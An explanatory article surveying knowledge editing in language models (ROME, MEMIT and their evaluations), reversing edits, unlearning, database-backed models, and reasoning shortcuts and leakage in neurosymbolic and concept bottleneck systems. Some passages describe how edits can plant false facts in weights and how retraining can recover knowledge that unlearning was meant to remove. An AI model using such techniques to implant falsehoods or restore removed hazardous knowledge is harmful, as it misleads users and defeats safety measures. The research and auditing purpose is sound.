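*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME starts with *causal tracing*, a search for the part of the model that recalls a fact. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves every intermediate state. The researcher then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely. On a third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one of the saved states. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that state carried information needed to recall the fact.

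Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At this position the MLP layers mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

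ROME treats one of these MLP layers as a memory that returns a *value* for each *key*. If k is the list of the activations of the layer's neurons, and W is a matrix with the neurons' fixed vectors as its columns, the layer adds Wk to the running state. The key for the Eiffel Tower, k\*, is the list of activations at the end of the name, averaged over texts that put different words before it. The new value, v\*, is a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer outputs it. A program searches for v\* step by step, with a penalty for changing how the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. ROME then replaces W with Ŵ:

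Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The vector v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output the editor wants and the current output. C is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. When Ŵ is multiplied by the key k\*, the denominator cancels and Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

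The matrix C in ROME's formula limits how much an edit changes other facts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and one output, where +1 means Paris and −1 means Rome. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), and W is (1, 0.5), so both buildings get +1. Subtracting 2 from the first weight moves the tower to Rome, but it also lowers the Louvre's output to −0.2, on the Rome side. If C comes from these two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the Louvre's key. ROME subtracts twice that vector, so W becomes (−1, 2). The tower now gets −1 and the Louvre still gets +1. With a third building this would generally fail, because two weights can't set three outputs independently. A real layer handles far more keys than it has neurons, so the formula can only keep the total disturbance small.

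In tests on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one almost every time, and 96.4 per cent of the time when the prompt was reworded. The model's answers about similar subjects were correct in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the new fact, reduced that figure to 40.4 per cent.

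The edits also affected longer texts. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. They warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims without evidence. Edits work in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's famous landmark. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts and didn't intend it for large-scale use.

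A method for many facts followed the same year. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presented MEMIT, which changes W by

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of R are the gaps between their desired and current outputs. C₀ is ROME's table of joint activity multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the method protects existing associations. MEMIT finds the best compromise between new facts and old ones, whereas ROME forces each new output to be exact. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). After MEMIT made 10,000 edits in one batch, GPT-J gave 96.7 per cent of the new answers, compared with 21 per cent when ROME made the same edits one at a time.

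### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME's success looked like evidence that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing it at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is strongest.

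The tracing results did not predict how well edits would work. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts in the first three layers or in layers 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 changed those facts too.

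ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. That weakens the statistical result but strengthens the practical one, because an edit can work at nearly any layer. This is probably because every layer adds to the same running state, so a strong enough vector from one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues found a relation between tracing and editing when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, but even then the choice of layer predicted editing success much better than tracing did. So a developer who changes the tower's location with ROME has shown that the layer can control the answer, but has learned little about where the model stored "Paris".

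### Asking the edited model an ordinary question

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that the tests were too easy. They collected real questions that models had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and used six methods to insert the right answers. Then they asked the questions in the usual way and let each model write until it stopped.

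On Llama-2-7b-chat, the methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent under the older tests. ROME reached 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2 per cent. A version of fine-tuning did slightly better, at 61.1 per cent.

Two features of the older tests caused most of the gap. First, if the edited model got a word wrong, the test replaced it with the right one before checking the next word, so an early mistake didn't affect the rest of the answer. The right answer about Stern is "Horacio Coppola", for example, so a wrong first name would be replaced with "Horacio". Second, the test cut the answer off at the length of the right one, so it missed any wrong information the model added after a right answer. Such additions were the main reason a method called GRACE fell from 98 per cent to about 1.

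When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10 per cent. MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch, but a company receives corrections over months and can't hold them all back for a single batch. The models in these tests had 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. The flaws in the older tests would inflate results on any model.

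### What should follow from an edit

If the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome, it also moves to Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models draw such conclusions. One of their six tests covers logical rules, including the rule that something in one place is also in any larger place that contains it. Others check whether the edit still holds when the subject is called by another name, whether the model can combine the new fact with facts it already had, and whether unrelated facts about the subject stay the same.

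The scores cover only edits that had worked on the direct question and follow-up questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged only 38 to 66 per cent. The edited models had little trouble with alternative names but more with logical consequences, especially for famous subjects like the Eiffel Tower, about which a model has learned many connected facts. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

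Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This did better than any of the editing methods, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

Newer methods haven't closed the gap. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editors to GPT-J on the same benchmark. On average, the editors updated 62.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. The two problems are connected because facts with similar keys tend to change together, whether or not they should. Their own method plans changes to neighbouring facts jointly and rejects edits that look too risky. It improved both measures by at least 7 per cent.

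The problem also affects larger models. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B fictional updates, such as a new chief executive for McDonald's. They then asked questions that depended on the updates, such as what slogan is used by the company this person runs. Without writing out its reasoning, the ROME-edited model recalled 90.3 per cent of the new facts in their original wording and 37.7 per cent when the question was rephrased. It correctly answered only 3 per cent of the questions that required combining a new fact with an old one.

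Gao and colleagues then showed that training can do far better. One copy of the model read a short story about each update and answered questions that needed it. They trained a second copy to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story. The second copy correctly answered 93.8 per cent of the combined questions, and 71.9 per cent of those that needed two or three new facts. Much of the gain came from training itself, since plain fine-tuning on direct questions reached 86.5 per cent.

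Weights can hold a new fact in a form that the model reasons from. But the developer still has no list of what else the training changed, and the trained model got about one in ten questions about neighbouring facts wrong. Gao and colleagues also put the new knowledge in a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, so the original weights presumably still encode the old chief executive.

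### Getting the old fact back

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite the old fact. They looked for a *mask*, a fixed set of weights in the edited layer, that would restore edited models' old answers when those weights were set to zero. If each edit rewrites its fact differently, a mask that undoes one edit shouldn't undo another.

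They trained one mask for each combination of method and model, using 3,000 edits for ROME. The training objective favored masks that made the old answer more likely than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's other outputs close to those of the original. They then applied each mask to edits not used in training. Before masking, the edited models almost never gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

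| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top answer as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more likely than the new one. The mask could cause that just by breaking the edit, so the last column is better evidence. It shows that in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, the model's first choice returned to what it was before the edit. Nobody gave the mask the old answers to these questions, so most of the information must have survived in the model. However, the unseen edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, and a mask might do worse on a new relation.

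Removing weights can damage a model, so Holmov and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. ROME had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. But in LLaMA edited with MEMIT, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

Holmov and colleagues then examined how the edits had worked. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed the model towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it had pushed towards the original one. Attention in later layers picked up this signal and passed it on, while later MLP layers behaved much as they would have for the original fact. With the mask in place, the extra attention largely disappeared. They conclude that the edit suppresses the old fact by overpowering it with a stronger signal. When they kept the mask active while ROME was making its edits, the success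 rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so ROME depends heavily, but not entirely, on the masked weights.

This would help explain why an edited model can say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still treat it as being in France. The edit makes "Rome" a highly probable answer to one kind of question but leaves the model's other knowledge about the tower unchanged. It also makes the model's confidence a poor guide to truth. GPT-2 XL gave the true facts an average probability of 0.045 before editing and the false replacements 0.87 afterwards.

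*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that an auditor can use the rank-one form of a ROME edit to find which layer was changed, and the edited weights to identify which relation was changed. Someone who downloads a model from an unofficial source could use such methods to look for planted falsehoods. Similar tools could also restore a fact that a developer had good reason to remove.

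### Hiding a fact and removing it

*Unlearning* methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as a private person's details or instructions for a weapon. Shone and Dunlap examined what individual neurons contribute and found that most of the methods they tested hide knowledge instead of removing it.

Retraining can also reveal facts that remain in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a test in which a researcher retrains a model on some of the facts it was supposed to lose, then asks it about the rest. The facts are independent of one another, so the retraining examples give no clue to the remaining answers. If those answers return, the weights still held them. The results agreed with earlier evidence that current unlearning methods fail against attacks that real removal would withstand.

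*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about two common methods, RMU and NPO. After either one, a measure of the model's internal knowledge fell to the level found for things it had never known. But the paper defines knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it out, and notes that a little retraining can restore some of it. Both findings can be true, and which one matters depends on whether someone seeking the information can only type questions or can also download the weights and retrain them.

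A model may also give false answers about a person it is meant to have forgotten. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) treats this as hiding the knowledge, and proposes training the model to assign equal probability to every option in a multiple-choice question. The resulting models declined to answer more than 90 per cent of open questions about the person. Refusing is better than answering falsely, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights either. The retraining test would be a stricter check.

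### Changing a record

In a symbolic store, an editor changes the tower's location by replacing (Eiffel Tower, located\_in, Paris) with (Eiffel Tower, located\_in, Rome). If the store also contains (Rome, located\_in, Italy), the rule for locations now yields the conclusion that the tower is in Italy. An engine that saves its conclusions can use their provenance to find and update those affected by the edit. Statements about the Louvre don't change, because none of them depends on the tower's location.

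The edit updates only the facts the engine derives from it. If the store also holds the tourist guide's statement that the tower is in France, the edit does not change that statement, and the store now places the tower in both Italy and France. A rule that no building can be in two countries would expose the conflict, though a person might still have to decide which statement to withdraw. Edited networks showed much the same inconsistency in the ripple tests, but in the store the editor can see both statements and where they came from.

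Few people want to give up language models for a store of triples, so researchers have tried to combine the two more closely.

### A language model that looks facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep specific facts in a database from the start, a design they call LMLM. For a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the weights hold general knowledge, such as that people are born on some date and in some place, and the database holds the particular details.

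To create the training text, GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained to do the same then marked about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million triples. In the marked text, a lookup request comes before each fact, followed by the value from the database. Training ignores the model's errors on those values, so it does little to make the model memorise them, but it does teach the model when to request a lookup and what to request. In use, the model writes a request such as "Napoleon, birth date", a program finds the closest match in the database, and the model continues from there.

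The largest of these models had 382 million parameters. In biographies it wrote, 31.9 per cent of the facts were correct by a standard measure, compared with 14 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34 per cent, although it had trained on much broader text than Wikipedia.

They tested deletion on a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions each, using a 1-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.2. They deleted the records for 5 per cent of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never seen the deleted data, and performance on everything else stayed the same. With NPO, the strongest unlearning method they compared, the model lost some general ability.

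Fictional authors are an easy case because their details appear nowhere else in the training text. Facts about a real person appear in many sentences, and the program that marks them will miss some. When Zhao and colleagues disconnected the database from the 382-million-parameter model, it still scored 38.5 per cent on a test of completing factual statements, down from 58.1. Some of those answers, such as a person's occupation, are easy to guess, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

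The design has other drawbacks. Someone has to mark up the whole training text, and each lookup adds tokens during training and use. The database covers only simple facts about named things, and it contains errors. Because the program accepts approximate matches, it may return a similar record after an editor deletes the right one. An ordinary model given whole Wikipedia articles with each question scored 75.8 per cent at completing factual statements, against 58.7 for an LMLM of the same size, though it did worse on biographies. Zhao and colleagues only had enough computing power to test small models, so it is unclear how much a large one would still memorise.

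### When the record and the weights disagree

Most systems that use an outside store add it to a language model whose weights already contain a version of the facts, so updating the store creates a conflict with the weights. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested how models handle these conflicts, using real updates and corrections instead of invented ones.

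Feng and colleagues assembled 1,500 problems in three areas: chains of facts from Wikidata, programming with current software libraries, and mathematics. In one problem, the model must say where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model trained before July 2024 may start from Rishi Sunak instead of Keir Starmer and get the first step wrong. For each problem, the researchers first asked about every necessary fact separately, ten times, to find the ones the model lacked. Then they gave it the problem twice, once alone and once with the correct versions of those facts.

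The correct facts helped surprisingly little. Some models did worse with them than without, and performance fell further as the number of facts grew. Sometimes a model's reasoning didn't use the new facts, and sometimes it used them all and still reached the wrong answer.

Part of the decline may have come simply from the model having to pick out the facts it needed, because in some runs it received the facts for several problems together. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The results don't contradict the advantage that Cohen and colleagues found for putting a fact in the prompt, because they compared it with editing the weights, which did even worse, and their follow-up questions were simpler.

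If an ordinary language model reads the record and does the reasoning itself, it can still answer from an old fact in its weights. An editor can change the record to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the log can show that the model received the change, but the model can still say "France" when asked which country the tower is in. A design like LMLM should have less of this problem, since its weights hold fewer competing facts. The problem doesn't arise if a symbolic engine works out the answer and the language model only puts it into words, because the engine has no memory of its own.

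## Whether learned symbols mean what their labels say

A symbolic engine with no memory depends entirely on the symbols it receives. If a person entered them, an auditor can trace the engine's record back to that person or to a source. But in many hybrid systems, a neural network assigns the symbols to an image or text. The record then starts from a symbol such as "red light", and an auditor has to know whether the network applies that symbol to red lights.

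Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, described an older form of the problem in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, then took the names as evidence of what the programs could do. McDermott suggested renaming a procedure like UNDERSTAND to G0034, to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something.

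The Eiffel Tower example also works with names like G1 and R1. If the store contains (G1, R1, G2) and (G2, R1, G3), the rule for locations gives (G1, R1, G3), because the engine only checks whether symbols match. Readers use the words "Paris" and "located_in" to understand what the editor meant. In a store written by hand, such names are usually good enough, because the person who chose each name also decided which statements to make with it.

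When a network supplies the symbols, a person chooses their names, but training determines when the network applies them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the problem, gives the example of a program that adds two handwritten digits. The programmer creates ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. Since the order doesn't affect the sum, the network may use the "left" symbols for the right digit, and no one could tell from its answers.

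### Right answers from wrong symbols

Developers usually train such systems on final answers alone, because labelling every intermediate symbol is expensive. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out how much this leaves open. Let g be the true concepts in an input, such as two digits, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A *remapping* α replaces the true concepts with the ones the network reports. It is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the correct mapping and still satisfies

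β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The full definition also covers networks that spread probability over several symbols. The simpler version lets researchers count the shortcuts, but it assumes that the input shows the concepts unambiguously and that the concepts determine the answer.

Suppose the task is to say whether two bits differ. There are four possible pairs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. The pairs 00 and 11 have the same answer, as do 01 and 10. A remapping keeps every answer right if it sends each pair to itself or to the other pair with the same answer, so 2⁴ = 16 remappings pass. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the task is to say whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, each of the eight triples can be sent to any of the four with the same answer, so 4⁸ = 65,536 remappings keep every answer right.

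These counts already assume that the training data includes every combination, so more data of the same kind can't lower them. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of hybrid system until they had 30 nearly perfect runs of each. On the three-bit task, every run learned a shortcut. On the task of adding two digits, 83 to 100 per cent of runs did, depending on the system.

The figure fell to zero on both tasks when the networks had to process each bit or digit separately. This can work for addition because a network that reads two images of a 3 in the same way must read each as 3 to get the correct sum of 6.

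That argument holds only if the training data contains such pairs. In another experiment, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and no pair mixed an even digit with an odd one. The networks still processed each digit separately. One system, Logic Tensor Networks, scored 98.1 out of 100 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits. An auditor who checked only its sums would have found almost no errors, although the system had misread nearly every digit.

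### Zeros and red lights

Marra and colleagues describe a version of the digit exercise with even less supervision. The network receives three images and is trained only to make the first two digits add up to the third, without being given any of the sums. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a general type of shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rules trivially without learning the concepts. The risk is greatest when the rules provide most of the supervision.

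In this case, a single correctly labeled image of a 1 would solve the problem, provided the network reads all images of a digit alike and is trained on every valid combination. The network must read 0 as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If it reads 1 as k, it must read 2 as 2k, 3 as 3k and so on up to 9k. No digit is larger than 9, so k is either 0 or 1, and the only possible readings are all zeros and the correct one. The labeled image would rule out all zeros. If the training data contained no digit above 4, though, k could also be 2, and the network could double every digit without breaking the rule.

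The other case that Marra and colleagues discuss is a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. The network can report a red light whenever it detects either one, because both lead to the same decision. This becomes a problem when a developer reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In the road | Network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
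|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |
| Both | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |

Testing the ordinary car's decisions could not reveal the mistake, even if the tests covered every combination. To find it, someone would have to compare the car's explanations with what was on the road. For example, if the car stops for a pedestrian at a green light, the record gives a red light as the reason. A formal proof could also mislead people. A verifier might correctly prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is active, but the proof would be useless because this network never activates that symbol.

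Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that shortcuts don't harm someone who only wants correct answers on the original task. The answers are as accurate as they would be with the right symbols, and they still comply with the rules. An auditor also wants to know the system's reasons and what it would do if a rule changed. Shortcuts therefore affect the information that the symbolic record was supposed to provide.

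The problem also appears with photographs of real roads. In the 2023 study, DeepProbLog learned to choose driving actions from dashcam images through 21 yes-or-no concepts. It scored 71.4 out of 100 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. When training included concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2.

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared hybrid systems trained on answers with systems that take their symbols from a general pretrained model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. They checked the trained system's symbols on questions that only it answered correctly. The symbols were correct in none of these cases on a test about family relationships, in 14 per cent on pictures of simple objects, and in 16 per cent on leaf identification, where people judged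 the symbols. The other system had failed on all these questions, so the symbols were probably harder to identify than usual.

One example has a different cause, a gap in the program's rules about families. The rules couldn't derive the right relationship from the true facts in a story. Scallop, the trained system, reached the right answer by outputting a false statement, "Benjamin is the son of Timothy". The definition of a shortcut assumes that the rule is correct. When the rule has a gap, training can reward a network for outputting false statements that fill it.

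Developers can look for shortcuts before training, since the number of shortcuts depends on the rule and the data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to check once found, but no known method quickly confirms the absence of shortcuts in every case. Checking whether any two labels could trade places isn't enough, because three or more can do so in a cycle. Some programs estimate the number of shortcuts, but they need simplifying assumptions, such as that the network handles each concept separately.

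### Information hidden in a concept score

Concept bottleneck models, which compute their answers from scores for named concepts, avoid much of this ambiguity because developers train them on labels for the concepts as well as for the answers. If developers train the part that produces the scores together with the part that turns them into an answer, they minimise

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer),

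where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The labels are 0 or 1, but the scores are usually numbers in between, which leaves room for extra information. Researchers call this *leakage*.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The model's concepts describe the tumour, such as its grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that. Training therefore rewards the model for encoding any hint of spread in its existing concept scores.

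Suppose the first part of the model gives high-grade tumours a score of 0.90 if the cancer seems confined and 0.99 if it seems to have spread. Both scores are right about the grade. The second part can then recommend a different treatment whenever the score is above 0.95. A doctor who sees "high grade: 0.99" will think the model is nearly certain about the grade. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) makes the general point that leakage prevents people from interpreting a score as the probability that the concept is present.

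Leakage also makes corrections risky. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.3 to a high-grade tumour that hasn't spread. The doctor sees the mistake and changes the score to 1. Because 1 is above 0.95, the model now recommends treatment for a cancer that has spread, so the doctor's correction made the recommendation worse even though it was right about the grade.

One way to measure leakage is to check whether a model is more accurate than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. If that predictor would be right 80 per cent of the time and the model is right 88 per cent of the time, the leakage is 8 percentage points. This measure misses leakage in a model that is inaccurate for other reasons.

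Parisini and colleagues instead use *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much information one quantity carries about another. In one of their artificial tasks, the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. If each is independently present half the time, the true value of one concept carries 0.31 of the answer's 0.81 bits. A score for that concept that carries more than 0.31 bits about the answer must therefore contain information beyond the concept itself. When the researchers gave the concept labels very little weight in training, the score for one concept became a strong predictor of both the answer and the other concept. Their measures also predicted how well models responded to corrections, and did so better than earlier measures.

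The most reliable way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts separately and round every score to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it. This reduces accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. The cancer model, for example, could not account for the spread of the disease, so a hospital might reasonably prefer the version that leaks.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) takes that side. One of its test models has 22 scores for named concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers. The paper argues that it is unclear in what sense leakage makes such a model less interpretable, and that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts also explain their decisions partially. That is fair as long as users know the explanation is partial. But if an applicant asks what would have changed a decision that depended mostly on the 500 unlabelled numbers, the 22 named concepts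 may not contain the answer.

### What happens when a person corrects a concept

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts as the model's average error after the correction minus its average error before, so a positive number means that true information made the answers worse on average. They distinguish correcting every concept from correcting only some, which is what a busy person is likely to do.

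A partial correction can be harmful even without leakage. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a patient's risk score for each of two conditions. The patient has the first condition but not the second, so the right total is 2. The model misses the first and wrongly reports the second, which also gives 2. If a doctor corrects only the missed condition, the total rises to 4. Correcting both mistakes brings it back to 2.

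Earlier work had proposed that leakage should be harmless under two conditions. The unlabelled part of the model should contain everything relevant that the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept should stay in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues proved that these conditions aren't enough by constructing cases in which the second holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely, yet correcting a score does arbitrarily large harm. The harm arises because the model learned to combine its unlabelled numbers with its own mistaken scores, and those numbers don't change when a person corrects a score.

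The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In experiments, Verghese and colleagues found more harm when the concept set was less complete. Training a model to do well after a person has corrected every concept reduced the harm from full corrections, but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. They then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. Together, the two methods made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, with no loss of accuracy.

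Results from other groups look better, but average accuracy can rise even when corrections spoil some answers. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information the scores can carry, and reports that average accuracy over many bird photographs rose steadily as people supplied the true values for more groups of concepts. A rise from 80 to 82 per cent, for example, could mean that a correction fixed five answers in a hundred and spoiled three.

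An auditor can also enter wrong values on purpose. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does this to find models that bypass their own concepts. If someone changes "red light" to "no red light" and the car still stops on an otherwise empty road, something other than that concept caused the stop. The test applies the idea that an explanation should hold under intervention. An auditor can run it without access to the weights if the developer lets them change the concept scores.

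### Rules taken from a trained network

Some researchers train an ordinary network first and then extract rules from it, instead of building named concepts into the model. Sawant and Krejčí present this translation of neural representations into executable rules as a link between interpretability research and neurosymbolic AI. NeSyFOLD, which Parth Padalkar, Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta introduced in 2023, extracts rules from image classifiers. It records whether each filter in the network's last convolutional layer, which detects some visual pattern, is on or off for every training image. A rule-learning program then finds a short list of rules that predict an image's class from these values. A typical rule might classify a room as a bathroom if filter 12 is on and filter 40 is off.

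The last step is to name the filters. The program compares the areas where a filter is active with outlines of objects in labelled images. If filter 12 overlaps most with bathtubs, the rule becomes "bathroom if bathtub and not bed". McDermott's test applies directly here. The rule classifies images the same way whether the filter is called "filter 12" or "bathtub", and the filter may respond to white enamel and so also be active on sinks. The overlap is some evidence for the name, but the finished rule doesn't show how much.

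Like the second models that Rudin objected to, the rules can match most of the original network's answers without describing how it computed them. The network's later layers combine the exact strengths of its filters, rather than switching them on and off at a threshold or applying a list of rules.

NeSyFOLD replaces the network's later layers with rules, which then make the decision. NeSyViT, a 2025 method for vision transformers (image models built around attention), also uses its rules as the decision layer, but first adds a layer and trains it towards a few on-off units. In both methods, the rules carry out the computation from the point where they take over, so an auditor can rely on them as a record of it. The audit then has to cover the new system, whose answers may differ from the original network's, and it must still check the names of the symbols.

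A model that learns the rules as well as the symbols can go wrong in more ways. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes *joint reasoning shortcuts*, in which wrong concepts, wrong rules or both produce the right answers. These shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels help less here, because a model can learn all the concepts correctly and still combine them by the wrong rule.

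### What it takes to fix the meaning

**Labelled concepts** are the most direct remedy. If people label every concept in every combination, only the correct mapping is left. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so the 21 driving concepts have about two million. A smaller set of labels may not be enough. In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, the three systems had digit scores of 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2 when given only some digit labels. Adding a term that encouraged the networks to use all the digits raised the scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6. Labels can also be wrong. On the driving task, poor labels for the concepts behind left turns made those concepts unreliable.

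Marconato and colleagues also describe a version in which people label only a few typical examples of each concept, and the network assigns each new input to the concept whose examples are closest. Under certain assumptions, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling, but the network has to place the concepts in clearly separate groups. That worked for digits and simple shapes but failed on the driving task.

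Renaming the symbols after training to match what the network learned works if the network has only shuffled them, for example by using "8" for every 4 and "4" for every 8. It can't work for the car, because one symbol covers both red lights and pedestrians, and no new name will separate them.

Changing the rules can sometimes help without any labels. For example, a developer could add a rule that the red and green lights are never on together. A network that reports a red light for every pedestrian would then break the rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. But the rule wouldn't stop the network from making the opposite mistake of reporting a pedestrian for every red light. An emergency vehicle with that fault would stop when it could have gone, which is safer but still wrong. Some rules also can't be extended this way. Addition, for example, is already fully defined, so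 any further condition would make it a different operation.

Training a network on **several tasks that share concepts** can rule out shortcuts that would work for one task alone. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained on a few pairs of digits learned to give the sum, the product or both. The table shows how well the networks recognized the individual digits.

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
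|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

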